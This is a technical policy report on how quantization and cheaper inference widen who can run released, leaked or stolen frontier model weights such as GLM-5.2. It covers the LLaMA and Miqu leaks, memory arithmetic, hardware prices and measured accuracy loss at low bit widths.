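# How more efficient inference changes the spread of frontier AI model weights

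## Model weights, how they spread, and what it takes to run them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it can do comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Weights are also called parameters, and developers usually give a model's size as its parameter count. The weights are stored as one or more ordinary files, and anyone with a complete copy has the model. The files are large, but anyone who has them can copy them, mail them on a drive or share them over a network.

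Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The software first cuts the user's text into tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. It then passes the tokens through the weights in a long series of multiplications, which yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. Anyone with the weights, some free software and a machine with enough memory can do this without an internet connection or the developer's permission.

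For most users, somebody else owns that machine. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to these closed models. This allows provider-side monitoring, in which the company scans requests and answers with automatic classifiers and can ban accounts that misuse the service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Its users can go through a hosting company or run the model on their own hardware without a provider, which is called local inference.

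The spread of model weights matters for safety only when people who have a copy can also run it. A trillion-parameter model is of no use on a cheap laptop. Most of the debate over open models is about who gets a copy, including whether developers should publish their weights and how well they guard the ones they keep. More efficient inference affects who can run a copy. Compression and related techniques reduce the hardware a model needs, and they work just as well on weights that were released or stolen long ago. The number of people who can use a model can therefore keep growing after its developer can no longer control access to it.

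### How copies spread

Copies reach the public by open release, by leak or by theft.

Open release is by far the most common way for weights to spread. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, gave its newest model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and resell them. The model has 753 billion parameters, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, put the files at 1.51 terabytes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model the following month and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI had released in December 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2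 is a good model for estimating hardware needs because it was about as close to the frontier (the most capable models of the day) as downloadable weights came in mid-2026.

A leak starts with someone who has legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers, whom it approved case by case. On Friday 3 March a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies were soon circulating over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone filed a request on Meta's own code page to add the unofficial link. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst combination,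 a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) quotes the magazine Vice calling the leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and reports that Meta would continue its open research anyway.

A person can have a model's weights but lack the hardware to run them. Over the next ten days, new software greatly reduced the hardware LLaMA needed. Language models of its class usually required several data-centre graphics cards costing $8,000 or more each, Willison (2023) wrote at the time in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, a technique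 called quantization. This shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to a 4 GB file and the 13-billion one to just under 8 GB. Willison had the smaller model working on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. By 12 March another enthusiast had the 7-billion model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. A day later someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token.

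At 26 seconds per token, a hundred-word reply takes almost an hour, and nobody in this account ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a laptop. Quantization was also only part of the reason a capable model could fit on one. Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Going from 175 to 13 billion parameters cuts the memory requirement about thirteenfold, while going from 16 bits to 4 cuts it by a factor of three or four. Most of the reduction therefore came from the better small model, and quantization then made that model small enough for a laptop that people already owned.

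The second well-known leak involved an already compressed model. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model drew attention because it performed unusually well. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported community tests in which it matched or beat Mixtral, then the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, and one benchmark on which only GPT-4 did better. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, which the company had built on Meta's Llama 2.

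Unlike LLaMA, Miqu leaked through a customer, which shows that a developer's exposure depends on everyone it has given a copy to. The leaked copy was also easier to use because it had already been quantized. At 16 bits, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, compared with about 38 GB at 4 bits. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that others soon produced an unquantized version. Expanding the file cannot restore the precision lost in quantization, but it does give people a convenient format for further training. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy, but it didn't stop anyone from running it.

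In a theft, unlike a leak, the person who takes the weights never had permission to hold them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights that compress well are quicker to steal. A thief may have good reason to keep the copy private, in which case the theft adds one new holder, whereas a public leak lets anyone with enough storage keep a copy.

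### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch, restrict or switch off the model for every user at once. It can't do this with published weights, because each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. If the developer takes down its download page, new users have to look elsewhere, but existing copies are unaffected.

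Copies also spread in versions the developer didn't make. On Hugging Face, Z.ai's *GLM-5.2* collection shows 2.73 million downloads for the main version of the model and another 1.69 million for one at 8 bits per weight. Unsloth, a separate company, makes quantized versions of popular models. Its *GLM-5.2-GGUF* offers this model at 1 to 16 bits per weight and had 480,497 downloads in a single month. Download counts overstate the number of people, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. But even if only one in a thousand of the 2.73 million downloads became a lasting private copy, there would be some 2,700 copies that no one could recall. Willison also counted nine companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, the day after the weights came out.

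In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain about LLaMA. Their central argument was that companies can update and control centralized models in response to abuse, while an open model, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent wider distribution, and whether it had sent takedown notices. Mistral seems to have made little effort to stop the leaked Miqu files from spreading. They were still online when VentureBeat reported the leak, and Mensch had left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

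The senators acknowledge in their letter that open weights let outside researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, and that keeping AI inside a few firms would entrench those firms. These benefits are as permanent as the risks, since a researcher who has downloaded a model can keep studying it whatever happens to the company. But permanence also makes a mistaken release more serious. A developer considering a release has to account for the hardware people own that day and for the hardware and compression they will have in later years. Anyone who had judged LLaMA in early March 2023 by the machines that could run it then would have been wrong within two weeks.

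### How much memory a model needs

The main hardware obstacle is memory. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights should sit in memory that the processor can read very quickly, because producing each token means reading a large number of them. (How quickly the processor can read them is usually what limits speed.) On a graphics card the fast memory is VRAM. The research group Epoch AI estimates the requirement with a simple sum:

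VRAM needed = weights + KV cache + runtime overhead

The weights term is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Models commonly come at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. For 4-bit models, Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes as typical, slightly more than half a byte because the compressed files also store some bookkeeping numbers. The KV cache is the model's working memory of the text so far, and it grows with the length of that text. Epoch AI assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, a model built along the lines of Meta's Llama, and 8 bits per cached number, which gives 6.6 GiB. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) Runtime overhead is the memory the software itself uses, about 2 GiB.

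A gaming card with 24 GB of VRAM, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts the card's memory as 22.4 GiB. Cache and overhead use 8.6 GiB, which leaves just under 14 GiB for weights, at 0.54 bytes per parameter. The same calculation gives about 40 billion parameters for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

Those ceilings depend on the assumptions, especially about text length. Models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache then takes up 15 GiB. This would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the 32 GB card. Someone who accepts slower or worse output can run a larger model by keeping part of it outside the graphics card or compressing it below 4 bits. So 27 and 40 billion parameters are reasonable limits for comfortable use, but not strict ones.

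For GLM-5.2 the weights swamp everything else. At 16 bits:

753 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,506 GB, or about 1.5 TB

And at 4 bits, on Epoch AI's assumption:

753 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 407 GB

Cache and overhead of the size Epoch AI assumes would add only about 2% to the 4-bit figure, whereas they make up nearly 40% of the total on the 24 GB card. GLM-5.2's actual cache will differ because its design is different. Some descriptions give the model's size as 744 billion parameters, a number that comes from Z.ai's GitHub page, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry *GLM-5.2*. Using that number would lower the 4-bit figure by only 5 GB.

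Real files tend to be larger than the formula's estimate. In *GLM-5.2*, Newkirk (2026) lists about 476 GB for a widely used 4-bit version, 17% above the estimate, and about 241 GB for a 2-bit version. Newkirk compiled these figures without running the model, so they should be treated as approximate. A size above the estimate is plausible, though, because files labelled "4-bit" often keep some weights at higher precision. The 2023 LLaMA files also came out at a little over 0.54 bytes per parameter.

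GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. These active parameters number about 40 billion. That makes it much faster than an ordinary model of its size, but all 407 GB must still be available because the next token may need a different 40 billion.

### The hardware people have, and what it costs

The table below applies Epoch AI's arithmetic to common kinds of hardware. The parameter counts are upper limits at 4 bits per weight and don't account for the memory used by the operating system and other programs, which can be several gigabytes on a laptop.

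| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Room for GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 8 to 16 GB, shared with everything else | A few billion parameters | No |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | About 12 billion | No |
| Desktop with one gaming card | 24 to 32 GB of VRAM | 27 to 40 billion | No |
| Large unified-memory desktop | 256 GB | About 460 billion | Only at about 2 bits |
| Large unified-memory desktop | 512 GB | About 930 billion | Yes, at 4 bits |
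| Server with eight 80 GB cards | 640 GB | Over 1 trillion | Yes, at 4 bits |
| Rented cloud machines | As much as the customer pays for | No fixed limit | Yes, even at 16 bits |

Phones, laptops and desktops with a single gaming card are ordinary consumer devices. People buy them for other reasons, so running a small model costs many users nothing extra. GLM-5.2 is far too big for any of these devices. They can run models of a few billion to 40 billion parameters, the best of which trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months on Epoch AI's benchmarks.

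The top of this range has become much more expensive. Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500. By September 2026 the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, from Tom's Hardware, reported a similar minimum price in the United States. *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, also from Tom's Hardware, found third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500. Other graphics cards have become more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that graphics cards cost 35% more in October than three months before.

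In a unified-memory desktop, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so a very large model can fit without a separate graphics card. Apple's Mac Studio is the usual example. The 512 GB version went on sale in late October 2026 at $22,299 (Pandey, 2026, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*). Two 256 GB machines together cost $701 less, or about $10,800 each (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*). Apple charges about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte for the extra memory as it did for the same upgrade in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Even the cheapest Mac Studio, which has far less memory, rose 25% to $2,499 (Stout, *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra*).

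On these figures, a private buyer can get a machine that holds GLM-5.2 at 4 bits for a little over $22,000, though it's a tight fit if the real file needs 476 of the 512 GB. At 2 bits, the model fits on the $10,800 machine with some loss of quality. A small business, a criminal group or a determined hobbyist could easily afford either machine, though neither is a typical household purchase. Going from 16 bits to 4 divides the memory a model needs by more than three, but a 3.9-fold increase in the price of that memory cancels the saving for anyone buying it now. People who bought their hardware earlier still get the full benefit.

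The next step up from desktops is a server with several data-centre cards. The 4-bit version needs at least six 80 GB cards, and in practice the standard eight. The two- and four-card setups that Newkirk suggests have 160 or 192 GB in total, which is too little to hold a 476 GB model in VRAM. At the 2023 price Willison gave, eight cards would cost at least $64,000, excluding the rest of the machine. The original 16-bit weights would need nineteen 80 GB cards.

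Few people need to buy any of this. Cloud companies rent out data-centre cards by the hour, and customers load the weights onto the rented machine, so they pay for the memory by the hour instead of buying it. *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*, published by one such company, Thunder Compute, recommends renting to people who aren't sure that a big purchase would suit them. People who don't mind another company handling their text don't need the weights at all, because they can pay a host to run the model for them. In June 2026, almost all of the nine outside hosts that Willison found for GLM-5.2 charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

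At that rate, $10,800 buys about 2.5 billion tokens of output. Newkirk gives 3 to 9 tokens per second for the 2-bit version on an earlier 256 GB Mac Studio. Even at 9 tokens per second, that machine would have to run continuously for more than eight years to produce 2.5 billion tokens. The newer Mac Studio is faster, but probably not by enough to change the comparison. People therefore have little financial reason to run a model of this size at home. Those who do it anyway mostly want things a host can't sell them, such as privacy, independence from any company's rules, or the freedom to alter the model. Most of these reasons are innocent, but someone planning serious misuse would share them.

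## Quantization: storing each weight in fewer bits

Storing GLM-5.2's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them from about 1.5 TB to a little over 400 GB. Models usually lose little performance at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the loss depends heavily on the task, the size of the model and the quantization method. At 2 bits, the models that fit on consumer devices mostly stop being useful for complicated tasks.

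### How the rounding works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number only 4. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of these few allowed values, usually in five steps:

1. Split the weights into small groups, commonly of 32, 64 or 128.
2. Choose a scale for each group. The scale is the distance between neighbouring allowed values, and it has to be large enough for those values to cover the whole group.
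3. Round each weight to the nearest allowed value.
4. Store the position of that value as a short whole number, the code, and store the scale once for the group.
5. When the model runs, turn the codes back into approximate weights.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, give the standard formulas for rounding and restoring:

q = round(w / s) + z

ŵ = s × (q − z)

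Here w is the original weight, s the scale, q the stored code and ŵ the restored weight. The offset z is a whole number that shifts the codes so they start at zero.

A group of four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.45, spans a range of 0.75. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values with 15 gaps between them, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 and the offset is 6. At 2 bits there are 4 allowed values with 3 gaps, so the scale is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 and the offset is 1. Dividing the third weight by the 4-bit scale gives 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, and adding the offset gives a code of 8. The restored weight is 0.05 × (8 − 6) = 0.10.

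| Original weight | Code at 4 bits | Restored | Error | Code at 2 bits | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The average error is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.07 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the two middle weights, one negative and one positive, both become zero, so the difference between them is lost.

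Real groups contain more than four weights because the scale takes up space too. A 16-bit scale shared by four weights adds 4 bits per weight, which would double the size of a 4-bit file. A scale shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. But in a large group, a single extreme weight makes all the others less precise. If the 0.45 in the example were 3.45, the group would span 3.75, and the scale at 4 bits would be 0.25, as coarse as in the 2-bit version.

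### Better ways to round

Plain rounding treats each weight separately, even though their combined output is what matters. GPTQ, one of the two most widely used improvements, runs sample text through the model and looks for rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. After rounding one weight, it adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to make up for the error. Suppose two weights of 0.12 always receive the same input and must be rounded to multiples of 0.25. Plain rounding turns both into zero, so their total falls from 0.24 to zero. With error correction, the first still becomes zero, but its 0.12 is added to the second, which becomes 0.24 and rounds to 0.25, leaving the total off by 0.01.

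The other common method, AWQ, focuses on the weights that multiply large inputs, because they matter far more than the others. It multiplies those weights by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This shrinks the rounding error without changing the product. With a factor of 2, the weight of 0.12 becomes 0.24, rounds to 0.25 and acts as 0.125 when the model runs, so the error drops from 0.12 to 0.005. This works as long as the enlarged weights don't increase the scale of their group.

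The choice of sample text can greatly affect the quality of the compressed model. Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to compress Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 3 bits. The compressed model averaged 28% on their tests when the sample was Wikipedia text and 65% when it was worked solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 73% for the original model. Two files with the same name and number of bits can therefore differ widely in quality if their makers used different sample text.

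A codebook is a shared list of patterns that saves space by letting one number stand for several weights. *BTC-LLM* (2025) describes a method that reduces each weight to a plus or minus sign, cuts the signs into short runs, and replaces each run with the number of a similar pattern in the codebook. A codebook of 512 patterns needs 9-bit numbers. If each pattern covers 16 weights, that comes to 9/16 of a bit per weight, plus the space for the codebook.

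Using more bits for some weights than for others also helps. A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its weights in blocks called experts, and some experts tolerate rounding better than others. In *GEMQ* (2026), giving experts different numbers of bits raised Qwen1.5-MoE's average score on seven short-question tests from 44.1 to 58.4. Both versions averaged 2.5 bits per weight.

The methods so far quantize a finished model. A developer can get better results by quantizing during training, so that the weights adapt to the rounding. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes how to do this for a 4-bit model. At each training step, the software rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits, converts them back to a higher-precision format and uses them to compute the model's output. It then calculates how to change the weights to improve that output, and applies the change to a copy of the weights kept at higher precision.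 A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so if the calculation included the rounding, it would usually show no benefit from changing the weight. The software therefore leaves the rounding out of this calculation (the "straight-through estimator"). Over many steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm.

Lian and colleagues tried a method of this kind, DiscQuant, on Qwen3-4B at 3 bits. The quantized model averaged 68%, better than any version they quantized after training. But the method needs training hardware, suitable data and some expertise. Hobbyists mostly quantize finished models instead, which may take only a few hundred sample texts.

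### Models released at 4 bits

Some developers now quantize their models themselves and publish only the quantized version. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In the final stage of training, OpenAI trained the models' experts, which make up more than 90% of the parameters, to work at 4.25 bits per weight, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). (The extra quarter of a bit is an 8-bit scale shared by 32 weights.) The larger model's 116.8 billion parameters take up 60.8 GiB and fit on one 80 GB data-centre card. The smaller model takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many people already own.

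Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that such models write very long answers, and that quantizing them after training often reduces their quality substantially. Training at 4 bits let the model generate text roughly twice as fast, and Moonshot reported all its benchmark results from the 4-bit version.

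Each of these models stores some of its weights in more than 4 bits. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and a 4-bit release from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. All three use 4 bits for the experts, which take up most of the memory and contain few extreme values, and keep most of the remaining weights at 8 or 16 bits. The practice has continued through 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes 4-bit training for that model's experts, and *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) tests newer models that were released already quantized, such as MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

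Releasing a capable model at 4 bits can both help and hinder its spread. Anyone who runs it at 4 bits has the same model the developer tested, with none of the loss that comes from compressing a finished one. But there is less room to shrink it further. Enthusiasts shrank LLaMA about fourfold within days of its leak, and doing the same to a model that arrives at 4 bits would mean going down to about 1 bit.

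Developers can also use the saving to build larger models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and was released at 4 bits. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.5 TB, as much as GLM-5.2 does at 16 bits. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version with the experts stored at 2.5 bits, is still meant for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 data-centre cards.

### Models trained at 1 or 2 bits

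BitNet, a line of research from Microsoft, reduces the number of bits much further. In its best-known form, every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Three possible values carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, which is why these are called "1.58-bit" models. Such weights also simplify the arithmetic, because multiplying by −1, 0 or +1 only means subtracting a number, skipping it or adding it.

A weight stored in so few bits holds less information than a 16-bit one, so a fair comparison is between models that use the same amount of memory. Ten gigabytes hold about 20 billion weights at 4 bits or 80 billion at 1 bit, ignoring the scaling factors stored with them. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports on models trained at 1 to 4 bits, with the allowed values placed where the weights cluster instead of spaced evenly. At equal memory, the models with more weights and fewer bits per weight usually performed better.

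If that holds for large models, a consumer gaming card could hold a model with well over 100 billion parameters, provided the model was trained to work at 1 bit. Existing models wouldn't benefit. Someone would have to pay to train new ones, so the advantage would go to developers who deliberately train models for small machines. OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stopped at 4 bits in the models described here.

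### Measured loss on different kinds of work

Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B at three precisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPTQ.

| Kind of task | Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (three tests) | Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Short questions (three tests) | Qwen3-30B | 73.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Reasoning and code (six tests) | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
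| Reasoning and code (six tests) | Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Using tools over several turns | Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 50.9 | 31.4 |
| Using tools over several turns | Qwen3-30B | 55.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 |

Most of the short-question and reasoning tests had only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. At 4 bits, no score in the table falls by more than 3 points. At 3 bits, the small model loses under 3 points on short questions but more than 20 on tool use, so someone who tested it only on short questions would think it almost undamaged.

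Quantized models keep most of their accuracy on short questions until somewhere between 3 and 2 bits per weight. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives average scores over eight tests for a model that takes up 96.8 GB at 16 bits. The average was 72.7 at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits and 58.7 at 2 bits. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the score dropped from 67.9 to 42.8 at 2 bits, and blind guessing would give 25. A version that distributed the bits unevenly, averaging 2.25 bits per expert weight, recovered much of the loss and scored 65.8 over the eight tests.

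Small errors from quantization can add up over the long text that reasoning models write before they answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Storing the weights at 4 bits did little harm. At 3 bits with the quantization method AWQ, the smallest model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. With another method, GPTQ, it scored 71.6% at 3 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4% on average at 3 bits, even with AWQ.

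In many of the new failures, the model found the correct answer and then abandoned it. The smallest model got 72 problems wrong at 16 bits and 265 at 3 bits with AWQ. It had reached the correct answer while reasoning in 139 of the 265, compared with 19 of the 72. Typically it then wrote "wait" or "but" and started a new line of argument. Lotfi and colleagues found that making such words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% and kept or improved accuracy in most cases, so a user can repair part of the damage without any training.

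Longer reasoning also reduces the gain in speed. Lian and colleagues found that quantizing Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with AWQ nearly quadrupled the number of reasoning tokens it produced. Even at 4 bits, the model took 292 seconds on one set of problems instead of 285, although it produced each token 1.2 to 1.4 times faster.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner and acting on the results. Performance on agent tasks matters more for misuse than performance on quizzes, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents for simulated customers of a telecoms company. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, solved almost as many cases at 4 bits (65.4%) as at 16 bits (66.7%), but the share of its tool calls that named a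 tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits.

The final score barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls per case, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only the cases solved with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions widened from 1.3 points to 16.7. A failed call does little harm in a chat with a patient customer but could do a great deal in a task where a wrong step can't be undone. Still, the rate of bad calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task that they tested. Quantization seems to have worsened existing weaknesses without adding new ones. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models, for example, rarely made this mistake at either 16 bits or 4.

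*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) also found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits in four coding models run as agents. But the test was so hard that the best model solved only 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, which leaves little room to detect a real loss. Quantization did change how the models worked. Over three runs at 16 bits, the smallest model solved 17 problems at the first attempt and 10 more after running its code and revising it. When quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, it solved none at the first attempt and 25 after revising.

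Quantization may do more harm on less controlled work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit agents lost 1 to 3% on tool use and planning but 10 to 15% on tasks from real applications. The programmer Alex Ellis, who runs a local Qwen model in a small software company, similarly reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that the worst problems are endless loops and invented facts, and that they show up most when someone quantizes the model to fit a consumer graphics card. That is one person's experience, but we would also expect loops from Lotfi and colleagues' results.

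Small models complete far fewer agentic tasks when their weights are stored in 2 bits instead of 3. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) gave three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters 67 tasks that involved looking up and combining weather data, mostly with instructions in Polish. The best model completed 48 tasks at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. The other two went from 31 to 10 and from 15 to 1. This is a small study by a single independent researcher, and the Polish instructions may have made the tasks harder, but all three models dropped sharply between 3 and 2 bits.

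The 2-bit version of GLM-5.2, which fits on a $10,800 desktop, may do better than this because larger models generally lose less from quantization. GLM-5.2 has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest model Prejzner tested. None of these studies tested an agent that large at 2 bits, so its performance on long tasks is unknown.

### Whether more training data makes a model harder to compress

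Developers train small models on far more text than they once did, because the extra text improves performance without raising the cost of running the model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, roughly a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. If heavy training made models lose more accuracy when quantized, the most capable small models would also be the hardest to shrink further.

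Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found exactly that. They trained 465 small models, quantized them afterwards and measured how much worse each became at predicting text. The damage followed this formula:

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

Here δ is the added prediction error, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantization. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the data. δ increases with more training data and decreases with more parameters. Each bit removed multiplies δ by the same factor, so going from 3 bits to 2 adds much more error than going from 8 to 7. Because the fitted values of a and b are similar, δ for a given P depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter.

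Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Their formula implies that, past a certain point, extra training data makes the quantized model worse even though it still improves the original.

Their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they used at most 26 billion training tokens, whereas commercial models are trained on trillions. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied saved snapshots from real training runs with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. They trace most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the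 quantization error rose early on, then stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens until the learning rate came down, when it jumped.

To separate the two causes, they trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. All the models were about equally sensitive to quantization. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different learning-rate schedule. The damage from quantization no longer grew with the amount of training data in the 160-million-parameter model, and it grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model. Averaging several versions of a model also made it easier to quantize.

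The amount of training data may still affect quantization error. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that in models quantized during training, the error also increased with more training tokens and decreased with model size. But those models were tested in a harsher setting, in which the numbers passing through the model are also at 4 bits. For ordinary weight quantization, the newer evidence looks stronger because it comes from much larger models and isolates the effect of the learning rate. It suggests that developers can keep training small models on more text without making them impossible to compress, if they choose suitable training settings. The small losses in performance at 4 bits in recent models also support this.

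### A quarter of a bit per weight

To fit GLM-5.2 on a 32 GB gaming card, quantization would have to shrink its weights to about 22.8 GB (21.2 GiB). This limit uses Epoch AI's figure of 29.8 GiB for the card's memory, minus its usual allowance for the KV cache and overhead.

22.8 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 753 billion weights ≈ 0.24 bits per weight

That is about a quarter of a bit per weight. A typical 4-bit file would have to become 18 times smaller. Using all of the card's memory for weights, with none left for the cache or overhead, would raise the figure to only about a third of a bit. For Kimi K3, the figure would be about a fifteenth of a bit.

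No method that gives each weight its own code can compress the model that far, because the shortest code is one bit. At one bit per weight, GLM-5.2 would still take up 94 GB, four times the space available. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) also notes that methods that go below one bit need a different way of representing the weights. One option is to replace a large table of weights with two thin tables of plus or minus signs that approximate it when multiplied together. To stay at a quarter of a bit per weight for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each thin table could have only 512 signs along its short side. A codebook would be similarly limited. With 4 bits to describe 16 weights, it could contain only 16 patterns, whereas 16 signs can form 65,536.

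There may also be a theoretical limit. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at 1.58 bits per weight, below which a network can no longer approximate arbitrary functions. Working 1-bit models suggest that this is not a hard limit in practice. But a quarter of a bit is far lower still, and measured losses are already severe at 2 bits in models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards.

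Quantization alone therefore isn't enough to fit today's largest open models on a gaming card. At 2 bits, a 32 GB card has room for about 90 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GLM-5.2. Anyone running the whole model on a machine with that card has to keep most of the weights off the card.

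## Running models that do not fit on the graphics card

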